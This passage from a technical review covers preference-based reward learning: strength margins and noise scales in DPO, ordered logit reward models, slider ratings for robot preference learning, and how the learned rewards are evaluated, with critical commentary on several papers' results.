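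The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the responses. The researchers compared score differences to decide which preference was stronger, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO six times for each method. The correlation in the table is between the learned gaps and the score differences.

| Training method | Accuracy on new pairs | Correlation | Win rate against plain DPO |
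|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.15% | 0.29 | – |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.18% | 0.29 | 54.9% |
| Score difference as margin | 71.85% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Score difference as weight | 72.05% | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| Learned margins, iterative pairing | 79.97% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Learned margins, random pairing | 71.09% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

Iterative pairing gave by far the best accuracy but not the best chatbot. Chittepu and colleagues found that it classified more of the weak preferences correctly and fewer of the strong ones, and suggest that it overfitted to noisy weak preferences. Random pairing was no better than plain DPO at identifying the preferred answer, but its learned gaps were the closest to the score differences and it had the highest win rate. It beat using the score differences directly by only 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error. Its lead was larger on AlpacaEval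 2.0 after adjusting for answer length, at 14.2 against 12.4 per cent.

Neither loss is consistently better. The weighted loss did much worse than the margin loss at training a chatbot here, but Wang and colleagues found the weighted loss better for training a reward model.

A smaller test used 5,000 UltraFeedback preferences as training data, and GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences. Random pairing beat plain DPO 62.2 per cent of the time, while using score differences as margins beat it 56.9 per cent of the time. The gap on AlpacaEval 2.0 was within the margin of error, and accuracy on new pairs was about the same as for plain DPO.

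No human annotators compared comparisons in these experiments. Chittepu and colleagues expect people to find the task natural and to answer it more consistently than a rating scale. But annotators would have to read up to four responses and two prompts for each answer, so a fair test would also measure how long each answer takes. The win rates in the table come from UltraRM, which was itself trained on UltraFeedback and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69 per cent of prompts.

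### Dividing by a prompt's noise scale

Khorasani and colleagues combine strength margins with the idea that noise varies by prompt. If q is a prompt's noise scale, the analyst can divide by it before or after subtracting the margin:

- dividing first gives -ln logistic(s/q - m), which they call "advantage-only";
- subtracting first gives -ln logistic((s - m)/q), which they call "whole-residual".

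With q = 1, both versions are the ordinary margin loss, but otherwise they treat the margin differently. With m = 1, dividing by q first means that s must exceed 2 for logistic(s/q - m) to pass one half on a noisy prompt with q = 2, and 0.5 on a clear prompt with q = 0.5. If m is subtracted first, s must exceed 1 for both prompts, but q changes how strongly training enforces this. At s = 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to s has magnitude 0.25 for the noisy prompt and 1 for the clear one.

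Whether to subtract or divide first depends on what the labels mean. If "much better" describes the size of the reward gap, the margin is in units of reward and the analyst should subtract first. If it describes how far the preference stands out from the noise, as the confidence reading holds, the analyst should divide first. Khorasani and colleagues could not distinguish these two cases in their strength audit of HelpSteer3.

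#### When the noise scale is identifiable

Choices alone reveal only the ratio of gap to noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that known margins can sometimes separate the two when the analyst subtracts first. Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with gaps of 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C. The margins are 2, 1 and 2, and q is 2. The three values of (s - m)/q are 0, 0 and 0.5. An analyst who knew these values and the margins, but not the gaps or q, could proceed as follows:

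1. Add the first two values and subtract the third, which gives -0.5.
2. The gaps must cancel in this sum, because the gap from A to C equals the other two combined. Only the margins remain, so the sum equals -(2 + 1 - 2)/q, or -1/q.
3. Therefore q = 2, and each gap is q times its value plus its margin, which gives 2, 1 and 3.

If the margin for A over C had been 3, the margins would also have cancelled, and q could have taken any value. The general condition for determining q is that no set of scores for the responses has differences equal to all the margins. Labels that add up perfectly, as ratings on a straight response curve would, therefore cannot identify the noise scale.

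The theorem also assumes that the values of (s - m)/q are known, but real data contain only labels. It also requires several comparisons for the same prompt, which real data rarely include. In HelpSteer3's training data, 22,112 of 22,756 prompts have only one distinct pair of responses, and only 12 prompts meet the theorem's condition. None of HelpSteer2's 6,765 prompts meet it.

#### Estimating the scale from many prompts

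Khorasani and colleagues instead estimate q by pooling information across prompts:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models with ordinary margins, each on four of the groups.
2. Use each pilot to compute the gaps for the group it didn't see.
3. Train a small network to predict q from features of the prompt, keeping it between 0.5 and 2 with a geometric mean of 1. Pairs whose gap falls short of the margin favour a larger q, and pairs whose gap exceeds it favour a smaller one.
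4. Fix q and train the final model.

The estimate thus measures how the pilots did relative to the margins. It may reflect human disagreement, but a prompt that is simply hard for the pilots can also get a large q.

Response length can also distort q, because the DPO gap is a sum over tokens. Khorasani and colleagues give an example of two prompts with the same margins and the same gap per token, where one gets a larger q only because its responses vary more in length. Their final version therefore divides each response's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the response. To keep the gaps at a similar size, it also multiplies b = 0.05 by 364.5, a typical response length in HelpSteer3, which gives about 18.2.

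#### Win rates

The table gives win rates against plain DPO on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The 95 per cent intervals extend about 3.5 points either way. MMPO uses strength as a soft label in DPO. SimPO does not use strength, and uses the average log-probability per token without comparing it to the original model's.

| Method | 1 billion | 8 billion |
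|---|---|---|
| Strength margins of 1, 2 and 3 | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO, with offsets of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| MMPO | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Noise scale, dividing first | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| Noise scale, subtracting first | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Noise scale, subtracting first, with length correction | 61.5% | 65.3% |

The full method clearly had the highest win rates, but strength labels seem to explain only part of its success. For the larger model, adding the noise scale to fixed margins raised the win rate by just one point. Fixed margins with the length correction but a constant noise scale reached 56.6 per cent, less than SimPO achieved without using strength. The large gain appeared only when the length correction was combined with a learned scale. The full method won 57.7 per cent of direct comparisons with the version that used a constant scale.

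Khorasani and colleagues trained each model only once, so the intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs. They also did not tune every competing method exhaustively, and the five pilots require computation that plain DPO doesn't.

The main judge was another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so a win means that it scored the response higher, not that a person preferred it. A second test on AlpacaEval used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate against reference answers from GPT-4-Turbo was 21.6 per cent with the full method, 17.8 per cent with a constant noise scale, 16.4 per cent with plain DPO and 15.3 per cent with SimPO. The full method did best under both judges, but SimPO did better than plain DPO only under Skywork-Reward-V2.

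## Fitting ordered levels instead of a continuous rating

Margins, weights and soft labels require a developer to decide in advance how far apart "slightly better" and "much better" are. An ordered logit model estimates those distances from the ratings. It uses the order of the levels but does not assume they are evenly spaced.

### From a perceived gap to a level

Suppose an annotator compares two responses on a seven-level scale, from -3 (second much better) through 0 (about equal) to 3 (first much better). The model works as follows:

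1. She perceives the reward gap as Δ + e, where the error e has the same logistic distribution as in the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Six thresholds divide the possible perceived gaps into seven intervals, and she reports the level whose interval contains her perceived gap.
3. If b is the upper threshold of a level, she reports that level or a lower one when Δ + e is below b, which has probability logistic(b - Δ).
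4. The probability of one level, with thresholds a and b, is therefore logistic(b - Δ) - logistic(a - Δ). For the highest level the first term is 1, and for the lowest the second term is 0.

The table uses thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and a reward gap of 1.

| Level | Perceived gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| -3 | Below -3 | 0.02 |
| -2 | -3 to -1.5 | 0.06 |
| -1 | -1.5 to -0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0 | -0.5 to 0.5 | 0.20 |
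| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.26 |
| 3 | Above 3 | 0.12 |

The true gap lies in the interval for level 1, but level 2 is slightly more likely because its interval is wider. Predicting the label by interval and predicting it by highest probability can therefore give different results, although *Beyond Binary Preferences* treats the two methods as equivalent.

Multiplying the gap, the thresholds and the error by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. The model therefore measures reward in units of the noise, as Bradley-Terry does. Replacing the logistic function with Φ gives the ordered probit model.

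With two levels and a threshold at zero, the ordered logit is the Bradley-Terry model. With three levels and thresholds at ±c, it is Rao and Kupper's 1967 model for ties, in which the first option wins with probability logistic(Δ - c). The "minimum perceivable difference" in the 2019 robot model of soft choice is the same parameter as c.

Cattelan fits the probit version to the Vienna students' choices of university and estimates the threshold at 0.153, London at 0.998 and Paris at 0.566. The model predicts that 185 of the 303 students choose London, 85 choose Paris and 34 have no preference. The actual counts were 186, 91 and 26.

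*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) places these models in the same family as models for continuous ratings. Members differ only in the function that gives the probability of each answer at a given gap. They all require preferences to be transitive. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time, with ties split evenly, then A must beat C at least 80 per cent of the time, so no set of thresholds can represent annotators who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

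### The slider as an ordered probit

The slider model of Wilde and colleagues is already close to an ordered probit. It adds a normal error and rounds to the nearest slider position, so the midpoints between positions act as thresholds. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, these thresholds are ε/σ apart. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.35, the 20 thresholds lie at ±0.14, ±0.43 and so on up to ±2.71.

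The two models would match exactly if the 2021 model added the error before the response curve levels off. It adds the error afterwards, so they treat the end positions differently.

Ordinal regression, the general name for such models, estimates each threshold separately from the data, which amounts to learning the response curve at a few points. Suppose a slider has seven positions, the response curve is tanh(Δ/2), and the error affects the perceived gap. The boundaries between positions are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 of the way from the centre to either end, and the curve reaches them at gaps of 0.34, 1.10 and 2.40. A straight line with the same outermost threshold would put the other two at 0.48 and 1.44.

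Agresti's fit to the typewriter ribbon data gives thresholds of 0.37, 0.83 and 2.40, so "moderate" covers a range of gaps more than three times as wide as "mild". The secretaries called a preference moderate 135 times and mild 52 times. Equally spaced scores of 1, 2 and 3 would hide this difference in width. The fitted model predicts that 11.6 of the 30 secretaries strongly prefer ribbon 3 to ribbon 4 and 11.0 moderately prefer it. The actual counts were 12 and 13.

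### Two losses for a reward model

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad and colleagues train a neural reward model to compute the gap between two responses, and learn the thresholds at the same time. They call this the first principled framework for reward modelling with graded preferences. Agresti fitted the same ordered logit to graded comparisons in 1992, so their contribution is to apply it to language models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, also from 2026, instead gives each response its own probability distribution over quality ratings.

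The likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's label. Let s be the learned gap. For the top level in the example, the loss is -ln logistic(s - 3), which is exactly Llama 2's margin loss with a margin of 3. The middle levels behave differently because they also have an upper threshold. The upward push on s is

logistic(a - s) + logistic(b - s) - 1,

which is zero when s is halfway between a and b. A pair labelled 1 therefore has a target gap of 1, and a pair labelled 2 has a target of 2.25. Under the margin loss, both gaps would keep growing.

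The all-threshold loss sums a penalty over the six thresholds. The penalty is -ln logistic(d), where d is the distance between s and the threshold, negative if s is on the wrong side. The table gives both losses for a learned gap of 1.

| Annotator's label | Likelihood loss | All-threshold loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.13 | 3.87 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| -1 | 2.24 | 3.37 |
| -3 | 4.02 | 9.87 |

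The all-threshold loss rises faster as the label moves away from the prediction, so a careless mark at the wrong end of the scale has more influence. The paper's printed formula for this loss seems to contain a mistake, because it gives labels of 0 and 1 the same target interval. The table uses a corrected version. If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, their experiments may understate how well this loss works.

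Both losses could also train a language model directly through DPO, but Afsharrad and colleagues report no experiments on this.

### Why the thresholds need a penalty

If the learned gap is 1 and the label is 1, the model gives the label a probability of 0.24. Doubling all the rewards and thresholds raises this to 0.46, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.99. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair has a gap in the correct interval, scaling up the rewards and thresholds can always reduce the loss further, so no finite solution minimizes it.

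Real data rarely meet that condition. One of their trained models put only 60.2 per cent of its training pairs at the right level. Even so, in a run on HelpSteer3 without any safeguard, the thresholds and rewards kept increasing throughout training.

To fix this, they add a penalty to the loss, equal to a chosen weight times the sum of the squared thresholds. Keeping the thresholds small also limits the rewards, because very large reward gaps would all fall in the top level and fit the weaker labels badly. The best weights were between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset. Developers therefore have to choose a penalty weight instead of setting margins by hand.

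The penalty affects the size of the learned rewards. Because the noise has a fixed scale in this model, shrinking the thresholds and gaps makes annotators look less consistent than they are. With a weight of 0.1, the thresholds also jumped between stable values during training. The researchers excluded models saved during these jumps from their evaluation.

Liu, Pan and colleagues argued against using the Rao-Kupper model for rewards. They said that its threshold needs tuning, that more levels would need more thresholds, and that a reward model doesn't have to predict ties. Learning the thresholds during training largely answers the objection about tuning. The thresholds also matter even if nobody wants to predict ties, because they determine how large a reward gap each label implies.

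Afsharrad and colleagues also show why the thresholds should be symmetric. Swapping the two responses should reverse the label, so a 3 at a gap of Δ must be as likely as a -3 at a gap of -Δ. If the highest threshold is c₃ and the lowest is c₋₃, these probabilities are logistic(Δ - c₃) and logistic(Δ + c₋₃), which are equal for every Δ only if c₋₃ = -c₃. Repeating the argument for the other levels leaves three thresholds to learn instead of six.

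They also tested six separate thresholds, reasoning that people may criticise more readily than they praise. But in a comparison, strong praise for one response is the same answer as strong criticism of the other. If the order of the responses is random, unequal thresholds can only reflect a bias towards the first or second position.

### Results against the other losses

The experiments used three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two training datasets and two benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of benchmark comparisons in which the reward model scored the right response higher. "Ordered logit" means the likelihood loss with symmetric thresholds.

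| Benchmark and training data | Base model | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
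| RewardBench, HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2 | Llama | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | 64.7 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3 | Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 62.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 61.5 |

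The ordered logit had the highest score of the four methods in seven of the twelve rows. The margin and weighted losses each scored highest in two rows, and soft labels in one. Three of the five rows where the ordered logit did not score highest were with Mistral.

The ordered logit averaged 71.1 per cent over all the rows, compared with 69.4 for the weighted loss, 69.1 for the margin loss and 66.8 for soft labels. It therefore looks like the best choice for a developer who has to pick one loss in advance. But its average lead over the best alternative in each row was only 0.2 points, so a developer with time to try all three alternatives would gain little from the ordered logit. The all-threshold loss averaged 68.0 per cent and the version with six separate thresholds 67.6, both below the margin loss.

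The researchers trained every model with a single random seed, so it is unclear how much these scores would change with a different seed. The main comparison also leaves out the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so it doesn't show how much the strength labels helped.

### Predicting the annotator's label

Both benchmarks test only which response gets the higher reward. To test whether the model also predicts how strongly one response is preferred, Afsharrad and colleagues compared its predicted levels with the labels on 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs. The ordered logit predicted the exact label 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one level 72.5 per cent of the time. Guessing at random among the seven levels would be exactly right 14.3 per cent of the time.

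The paper also reports higher figures on HelpSteer3 validation data, about 55 per cent exact and 85 per cent within one level. However, the researchers used validation data to choose which saved version of each model to keep, and the two datasets may differ in difficulty, so the HelpSteer2 test figures are the safer guide to performance on new pairs.

In another test, the researchers froze reward models trained with the other losses and fitted thresholds to their gaps. The best of these matched the label exactly only 16.1 per cent of the time, and the researchers conclude that the rewards and thresholds must be learned together. This comparison is not fully convincing, because the fitting procedure seems to have worked badly. The frozen model trained with the weighted loss came within two levels of the label only 44.0 per cent of the time. Always answering "about equal" would have done better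 unless most test labels were 3 or -3, the only labels more than two levels away.

### Are the errors really 87 per cent smaller?

Afsharrad and colleagues also claim that the ordered logit makes much less serious errors than plain Bradley-Terry. They measure an error by how far the wrong response's reward exceeds the right one's. On RewardBench, the average error was 3.827 for Bradley-Terry and 0.501 for the ordered logit, which is 87 per cent lower.

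These are raw differences in reward, and the paper's appendix does not describe any normalisation, so the two models' rewards may be in different units. Multiplying every Bradley-Terry reward by 0.13 would reduce that model's average error by 87 per cent without changing any rankings. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordered logit's rewards small, while the plain Bradley-Terry loss has no such penalty.

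Units seem to explain most of the difference, because the largest errors differ by about the same factor as the averages. The largest error was about 20 for Bradley-Terry and 2.5 for the ordered logit, a ratio of 8, and the ratio of the averages is 7.6. Each model's largest error was about five times its average. Dividing each model's errors by the typical size of its reward gaps would give a fairer comparison.

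The number of errors, which does not depend on the units, fell by 35 per cent, from 433 to 282. This compares only one training run of each kind, and the count is hard to reconcile with the main results. On RewardBench's 2,985 questions, 282 errors would mean an accuracy of 90.6 per cent, but the main table gives 84.3 for the same method, base model and training data. That table averages the scores of four categories, which may explain part of the difference.

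### Tests with wrong labels

The researchers also changed some of the HelpSteer2 labels before training. In one test they moved labels up or down by one level with equal probability, and in the other they replaced labels with random levels. The table gives RewardBench scores for the ordered logit with the Llama model.

| Share of labels changed | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
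| None | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving labels by one level did little harm. The changes went up and down equally often, so they added no consistent bias, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe them as systematic noise that the thresholds absorb. Moving a label by one level also never reverses a preference, since a 1 becomes either a 2 or a 0, so it may have little effect on a benchmark that checks only which response wins. The researchers did not run the other losses on the same labels, so the test doesn't show that the ordered logit is more robust. A better test would make some annotators always answer one level too strongly.

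Randomly replacing a quarter of the labels reverses the preference in about 11 per cent of all labels, and the score fell by 3.9 points when this was done. Some of that fall may be variation between runs, since the highest and lowest scores in the middle column differ by a similar amount.

### Cutting a slider into levels

An ordered model is the natural choice when annotators chose from a few labelled levels. With slider ratings, the analyst has to weigh the detail lost by grouping ratings into levels against the ability to learn the spacing between those levels. The table shows how much Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer locates the noiseless rating, remains after grouping when the noiseless rating is 0.3 and σ = 0.35. It assumes evenly spaced levels with known thresholds.

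| Levels | Information kept | Answers needed to match 100 exact marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 206 |
| 3 | 62% | 162 |
| 5 | 85% | 118 |
| 7 | 92% | 108 |
| 21 | 99% | 101 |

With noise this large, seven levels lose little information. If σ is 0.1, they keep only about half of it on average, because many different ratings then nearly always fall in the same level. The analyst should therefore estimate the noise scale before choosing the number of levels.

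Estimating thresholds precisely also takes many ratings. Cattelan estimated one threshold from about 4,450 answers, with a standard error of 0.007. With 20 answers, the standard error would be roughly 0.1, two-thirds of the threshold. A robot that learns from one customer should therefore keep the slider model, with its equal spacing, or take its thresholds from a larger group.

Five or seven levels seem a reasonable default for thousands of ratings from many people, with fewer if the outer levels are almost empty. One level should be "about equal", because that option produced most of the gain in the simulations by Liu, Pan and colleagues.

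The cuts should be symmetric around zero and fall between the round numbers where ratings pile up, so that a mark of 0.5 and a slightly misplaced 0.48 get the same level. The analyst should choose the cuts before looking at the learned rewards. If annotators use the scale differently, the model can also include separate thresholds for each person, provided that each has given enough ratings.

Cutting the scale into levels discards all differences within a level. With seven equal levels, marks of 0.55 and 0.80 both become a 2, while marks of 0.49 and 0.51 become a 1 and a 2. The analyst should therefore store the original slider positions and cut them only for the analysis. The analyst can then also fit the continuous model and check which model better predicts the levels of new ratings.

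## Testing whether the ratings improved the reward

After fitting a reward to slider ratings, an analyst still has to check whether it is better than one fitted to plain choices. This is easy in a simulation, where the researcher sets the true reward and can compare the learned one with it. Real annotators' latent rewards are unknown, so studies with people test how well the learned reward predicts new answers and collect opinions of the robot's behaviour.

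### Five measures

| Measure | What it compares | Needs the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The directions of the learned and true weights | Yes |
| Relative reward | The trajectory the robot picks and the best one available | Yes |
| Held-out log-likelihood | Predicted probabilities and answers set aside beforehand | No |
| Pairwise accuracy | Predicted and actual winners | No |
| Pearson Distance Correlation | The sizes of the learned and true reward gaps | Yes |

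Alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, can be high even when the robot behaves badly. Suppose the customer's weights for juice, seconds over the stove and metres travelled are (1.5, -0.4, -0.5), and the robot learns (2.0, -0.3, -0.3). The alignment is 0.98. But under the learned weights, juice is worth up to 6.7 seconds over the stove, whereas the customer would accept only 3.75. If fetching juice takes 5 seconds over the stove, and water is the same distance away and avoids it, the robot fetches juice when she would prefer water. Alignment also depends on the units of the features. If the engineers record stove time in minutes, it rises to 0.999, although neither set of weights changes its predictions.

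Relative reward is the true reward of the trajectory the robot picks divided by the true reward of the best trajectory. It ignores errors in the weights that don't affect the robot's plan, but Wilde and colleagues point out that it applies only to the scenarios tested. The ratio also depends on where zero lies, which comparisons cannot determine. The customer's favourite trajectory has a reward of 0.5. If the robot instead picks one with a reward of -0.7, the relative reward is -1.4. Adding 10 to every reward changes this to 9.3/10.5, or 0.89. It is safer to measure both rewards from that of the worst trajectory, -3.5, which gives 2.8/4 = 0.70 whatever constant is added.

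Held-out log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to new answers. It can be used with real people, but a score such as -36 means little without a baseline. It is also insensitive when the noise scale is large, because the model then gives a reasonable probability to almost every slider position, and bad predictions lower the score only a little.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the learned reward favours the option that the annotator preferred. It ignores the size of the gap between options and can miss large differences in behaviour. In one of Bıyık's experiments, ten people taught a robot to play a kind of mini-golf by choosing between shots. A linear reward trained on carefully selected pairs and a more flexible reward trained on random pairs each predicted 62 per cent of new choices. When the robot then played its best shot under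 each reward, people rated the shot 3.4 out of 9 for the linear reward and 5.1 for the flexible one. With ten people, this difference is uncertain, but there is a clear reason for it. A linear reward always favours extreme speeds and angles, so its best shot could not aim at a target in the middle.

### The correlation of gaps

Kaufmann and colleagues designed the Pearson Distance Correlation to measure whether a model has learned strength of preference. It is the ordinary correlation, across many pairs of options, between the absolute sizes of the true and learned gaps.

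The chatbot answers A, B and C had true rewards of 3, 1 and 0. Suppose that a model learns 3, 2 and 0.

| Pair | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 3 | 3 |

The model predicts every winner correctly, so its accuracy is 100 per cent. The true and learned gaps both have a mean of 2. The true gaps deviate from it by 0, -1 and 1, and the learned gaps by -1, 0 and 1. The products of the paired deviations sum to 1 and the squares in each column sum to 2, so the correlation is 0.5. Because the model assigns B a reward of 2 instead of 1, it would wrongly choose B over the earlier gamble between A and C.

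The formal definition draws the two options independently, so an option can be paired with itself. Including these pairs, which have a gap of zero, would raise the correlation in the example to 0.83. With thousands of options, the difference is negligible.

Shifting or stretching the learned rewards leaves the correlation unchanged, which is useful because ratings determine neither the level nor the unit of reward. But reversing them also leaves it unchanged, so a model that learned -3, -1 and 0 for A, B and C would pick the wrong winner in every pair and still have a correlation of 1. One should therefore always report accuracy alongside the correlation.

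For real data, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on a whole large dataset and treating its rewards as the truth when testing models trained on small parts of that dataset. This seems a risky way to judge slider ratings. If nearly everyone prefers both the spelling correction and the medical correction, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two corrections similar reward gaps. A model that correctly learned from ratings that the medical correction matters far more would then score lower.

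### Choosing which pairs to show

Because the robot could ask only 20 questions, Wilde and colleagues tested two rules for choosing them, along with random selection.

Information gain estimates how much the answer to a query will reduce the robot's uncertainty. The robot draws M samples of the weights and saturation parameter from its posterior. For each possible pair of videos, it computes

gain = (1/M) × Σ P(μ | sample) · log₂[P(μ | sample)/P̄(μ)],

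where the sum covers every sample and every slider position μ, and P̄(μ) is the average probability of that position over the samples. It then shows the pair with the largest gain.

In the earlier grid example, two equally likely descriptions of the customer predicted marks of 0.2 and 0.6, and a question about stove time could distinguish between the descriptions. The table gives the expected gain from that question in bits.

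| Form of answer | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Slider with steps of 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Soft choice as a three-position slider | 0.66 | 0.14 |

The slider gains more at both noise scales, but at σ = 0.35 its lead is only 0.06 bits per question.

The maximum regret method is used to find mistakes with high regret, which is the reward the customer loses if the robot plans with one set of weights when another is true. For each pair of candidate sets, the robot adds the regret in both directions and multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two candidates. It then picks the pair with the largest product and shows the best trajectory for each candidate.

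Suppose that the robot can bring water by a route that avoids the stove, or juice by a route that spends two seconds over it. Juice is worth 1 more than water, and each second over the stove costs c. If c is 0.2, juice is better by 0.6, and if c is 0.6, water is better by 0.2, so the losses from choosing wrongly sum to 0.8. Multiplying this sum by the earlier probabilities of the two values, 22 and 40 per cent, gives 0.07. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.06, and values of 0.2 and 0.4 give zero because juice is best in both cases. The robot therefore asks the customer to compare the juice route with the water route, which is the decision it has to make. This rule requires less computation because the robot doesn't have to consider every possible answer, but it asks only about trajectories that might be best.

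### The driving simulations

Wilde and colleagues simulated a driving task with ten features, including speed, smoothness and distance from another car. They combined 71 sets of true weights with four saturation parameters, for 284 runs per method. In each run, the simulated user answered 20 queries, each about a pair of trajectories from a set of 200, with σ = 0.1. The baseline was soft choice, modelled as a three-position slider.

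| Pairs chosen by | Answer | Alignment after 5, 10 and 20 queries | Relative reward after 5, 10 and 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Slider | 0.62, 0.81, 0.90 | 0.92, 0.98, 1.00 |
| Information gain | Soft choice | 0.52, 0.67, 0.79 | 0.89, 0.95, 0.98 |
| Maximum regret | Slider | 0.57, 0.71, 0.75 | 0.96, 0.99, 1.00 |
| Maximum regret | Soft choice | 0.47, 0.59, 0.67 | 0.91, 0.95, 0.96 |
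| Random | Slider | 0.52, 0.67, 0.77 | 0.89, 0.96, 0.99 |
| Random | Soft choice | 0.40, 0.52, 0.63 | 0.85, 0.89, 0.93 |

These figures come from the paper's numerical appendix (Appendix G). The main text gives slightly different alignments after 20 queries: 0.86, 0.76 and 0.75 for the slider with the three selection rules, and 0.77, 0.67 and 0.64 for soft choice. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and Bıyık's thesis repeats the main text's numbers. The slider leads by 0.08 to 0.14 across both versions.

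With every selection rule, ten slider answers produced better alignment than twenty soft choices, so the slider roughly halved the number of queries needed. The slider's advantage in behaviour was much smaller. Relative reward was about 0.5 before any queries, and even soft choices about random pairs raised it to 0.93.

The better selection rule depends on the measure. Information gain had the highest alignment throughout, but maximum regret had the highest relative reward after five queries. In further simulations, rewards learned from maximum regret queries predicted new random marks less accurately than rewards learned from random queries. Those marks often compared two mediocre trajectories, a kind of pair that maximum regret never selects.

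The simulated users followed the response curve and noise model that the robot assumed, so these results show what a slider can add if the model is right. The noise was also low. Wilde and colleagues repeated the experiment with σ = 0.3, closer to the 0.35 they used for real people. The slider still scored higher than soft choice on alignment and relative reward, but their held-out log-likelihoods were almost the same. In a simpler version of the task with four features, the slider's lead in alignment and relative reward was smaller.

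### The robot studies

Two studies used the drink-serving robot, with 18 people in the first and 14 in the second. Participants worked online and began by filling in a form about their preferences on the drink, the pan, the route, the height and the speed, which the researchers hoped would make their answers more consistent. They then answered 10 queries in each condition, in random order. After each set, they watched whichever of 120 trajectories scored highest under the learned reward, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that it fitted their preferences. Each person also used the slider to compare 10 random pairs, and the researchers held out these answers for testing.

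| Study | Condition | Held-out log-likelihood | Fits my preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Soft choice, random pairs | -51.2 ± 3.5 | 3.9 ± 0.2 |
| First | Slider, random pairs | -36.2 ± 2.2 | 3.6 ± 0.3 |
| First | Slider, information gain | -29.7 ± 1.2 | 4.2 ± 0.2 |
| Second | Soft choice, information gain | -46.0 ± 3.1 | 4.2 ± 0.3 |
| Second | Slider, information gain | -28.8 ± 1.3 | 4.5 ± 0.2 |

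The figures after ± are standard errors. The slider predicted new marks far better than soft choice in both studies (p < 0.001), but satisfaction with the resulting trajectories did not differ significantly. With random pairs, the soft-choice trajectory had the higher average satisfaction. Selecting pairs by information gain seemed to improve satisfaction with the slider's trajectory, though only at p ≈ 0.05.

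Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten queries of either kind were enough to find a good trajectory in such a simple task. This is plausible because the average ratings were already near the top of the scale. The studies were also too small to rule out a modest benefit. With standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3, they could easily miss a true difference of half a point. They could usefully have also tested a trajectory picked directly from the participant's answers on the opening form, which might have done as well as either method.

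Participants found soft choice easier, rating it 4.5 and 4.6 out of 5 in the two studies, against 3.8 and 3.6 for the slider. They also rated it at least as expressive as the slider, with scores of 4.1 against 3.8 in the first study and 4.3 for both in the second.

#### Slider marks as the test

Testing on held-out marks may favour the slider for reasons unrelated to reward. To predict a mark, the robot needs the customer's saturation point β as well as her weights, and soft choices give a poor estimate of β. Under the three-position model, she answers "about equal" whenever the gap is below β/2. If she actually does so only below 0.1β, the robot infers a saturation point one-fifth of the true value. Even with perfect weights, it would then predict slider marks badly, giving a mark of 1 for a gap that she would mark 0.3.

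Wilde and colleagues anticipated a related objection, that people may have biases specific to sliders. They reanalysed the first study, learning rewards from only seven queries and testing them on three slider marks and three soft choices from each person. Both slider conditions still beat soft choice (p < 0.05), but the difference between information gain and random pairs was no longer significant (p = 0.098). This is reassuring but not conclusive, since half the test answers were slider marks. Scoring the three soft choices separately would have tested the objection more directly. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes more generally that different kinds of feedback may introduce their own biases into reward learning.

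#### Comparison with guessing

The paper also gives no baseline for the log-likelihoods. Compared with the earlier figure of -30.4 for guessing evenly, the slider with information gain did barely better, the slider with random pairs did worse, and soft choice did much worse.

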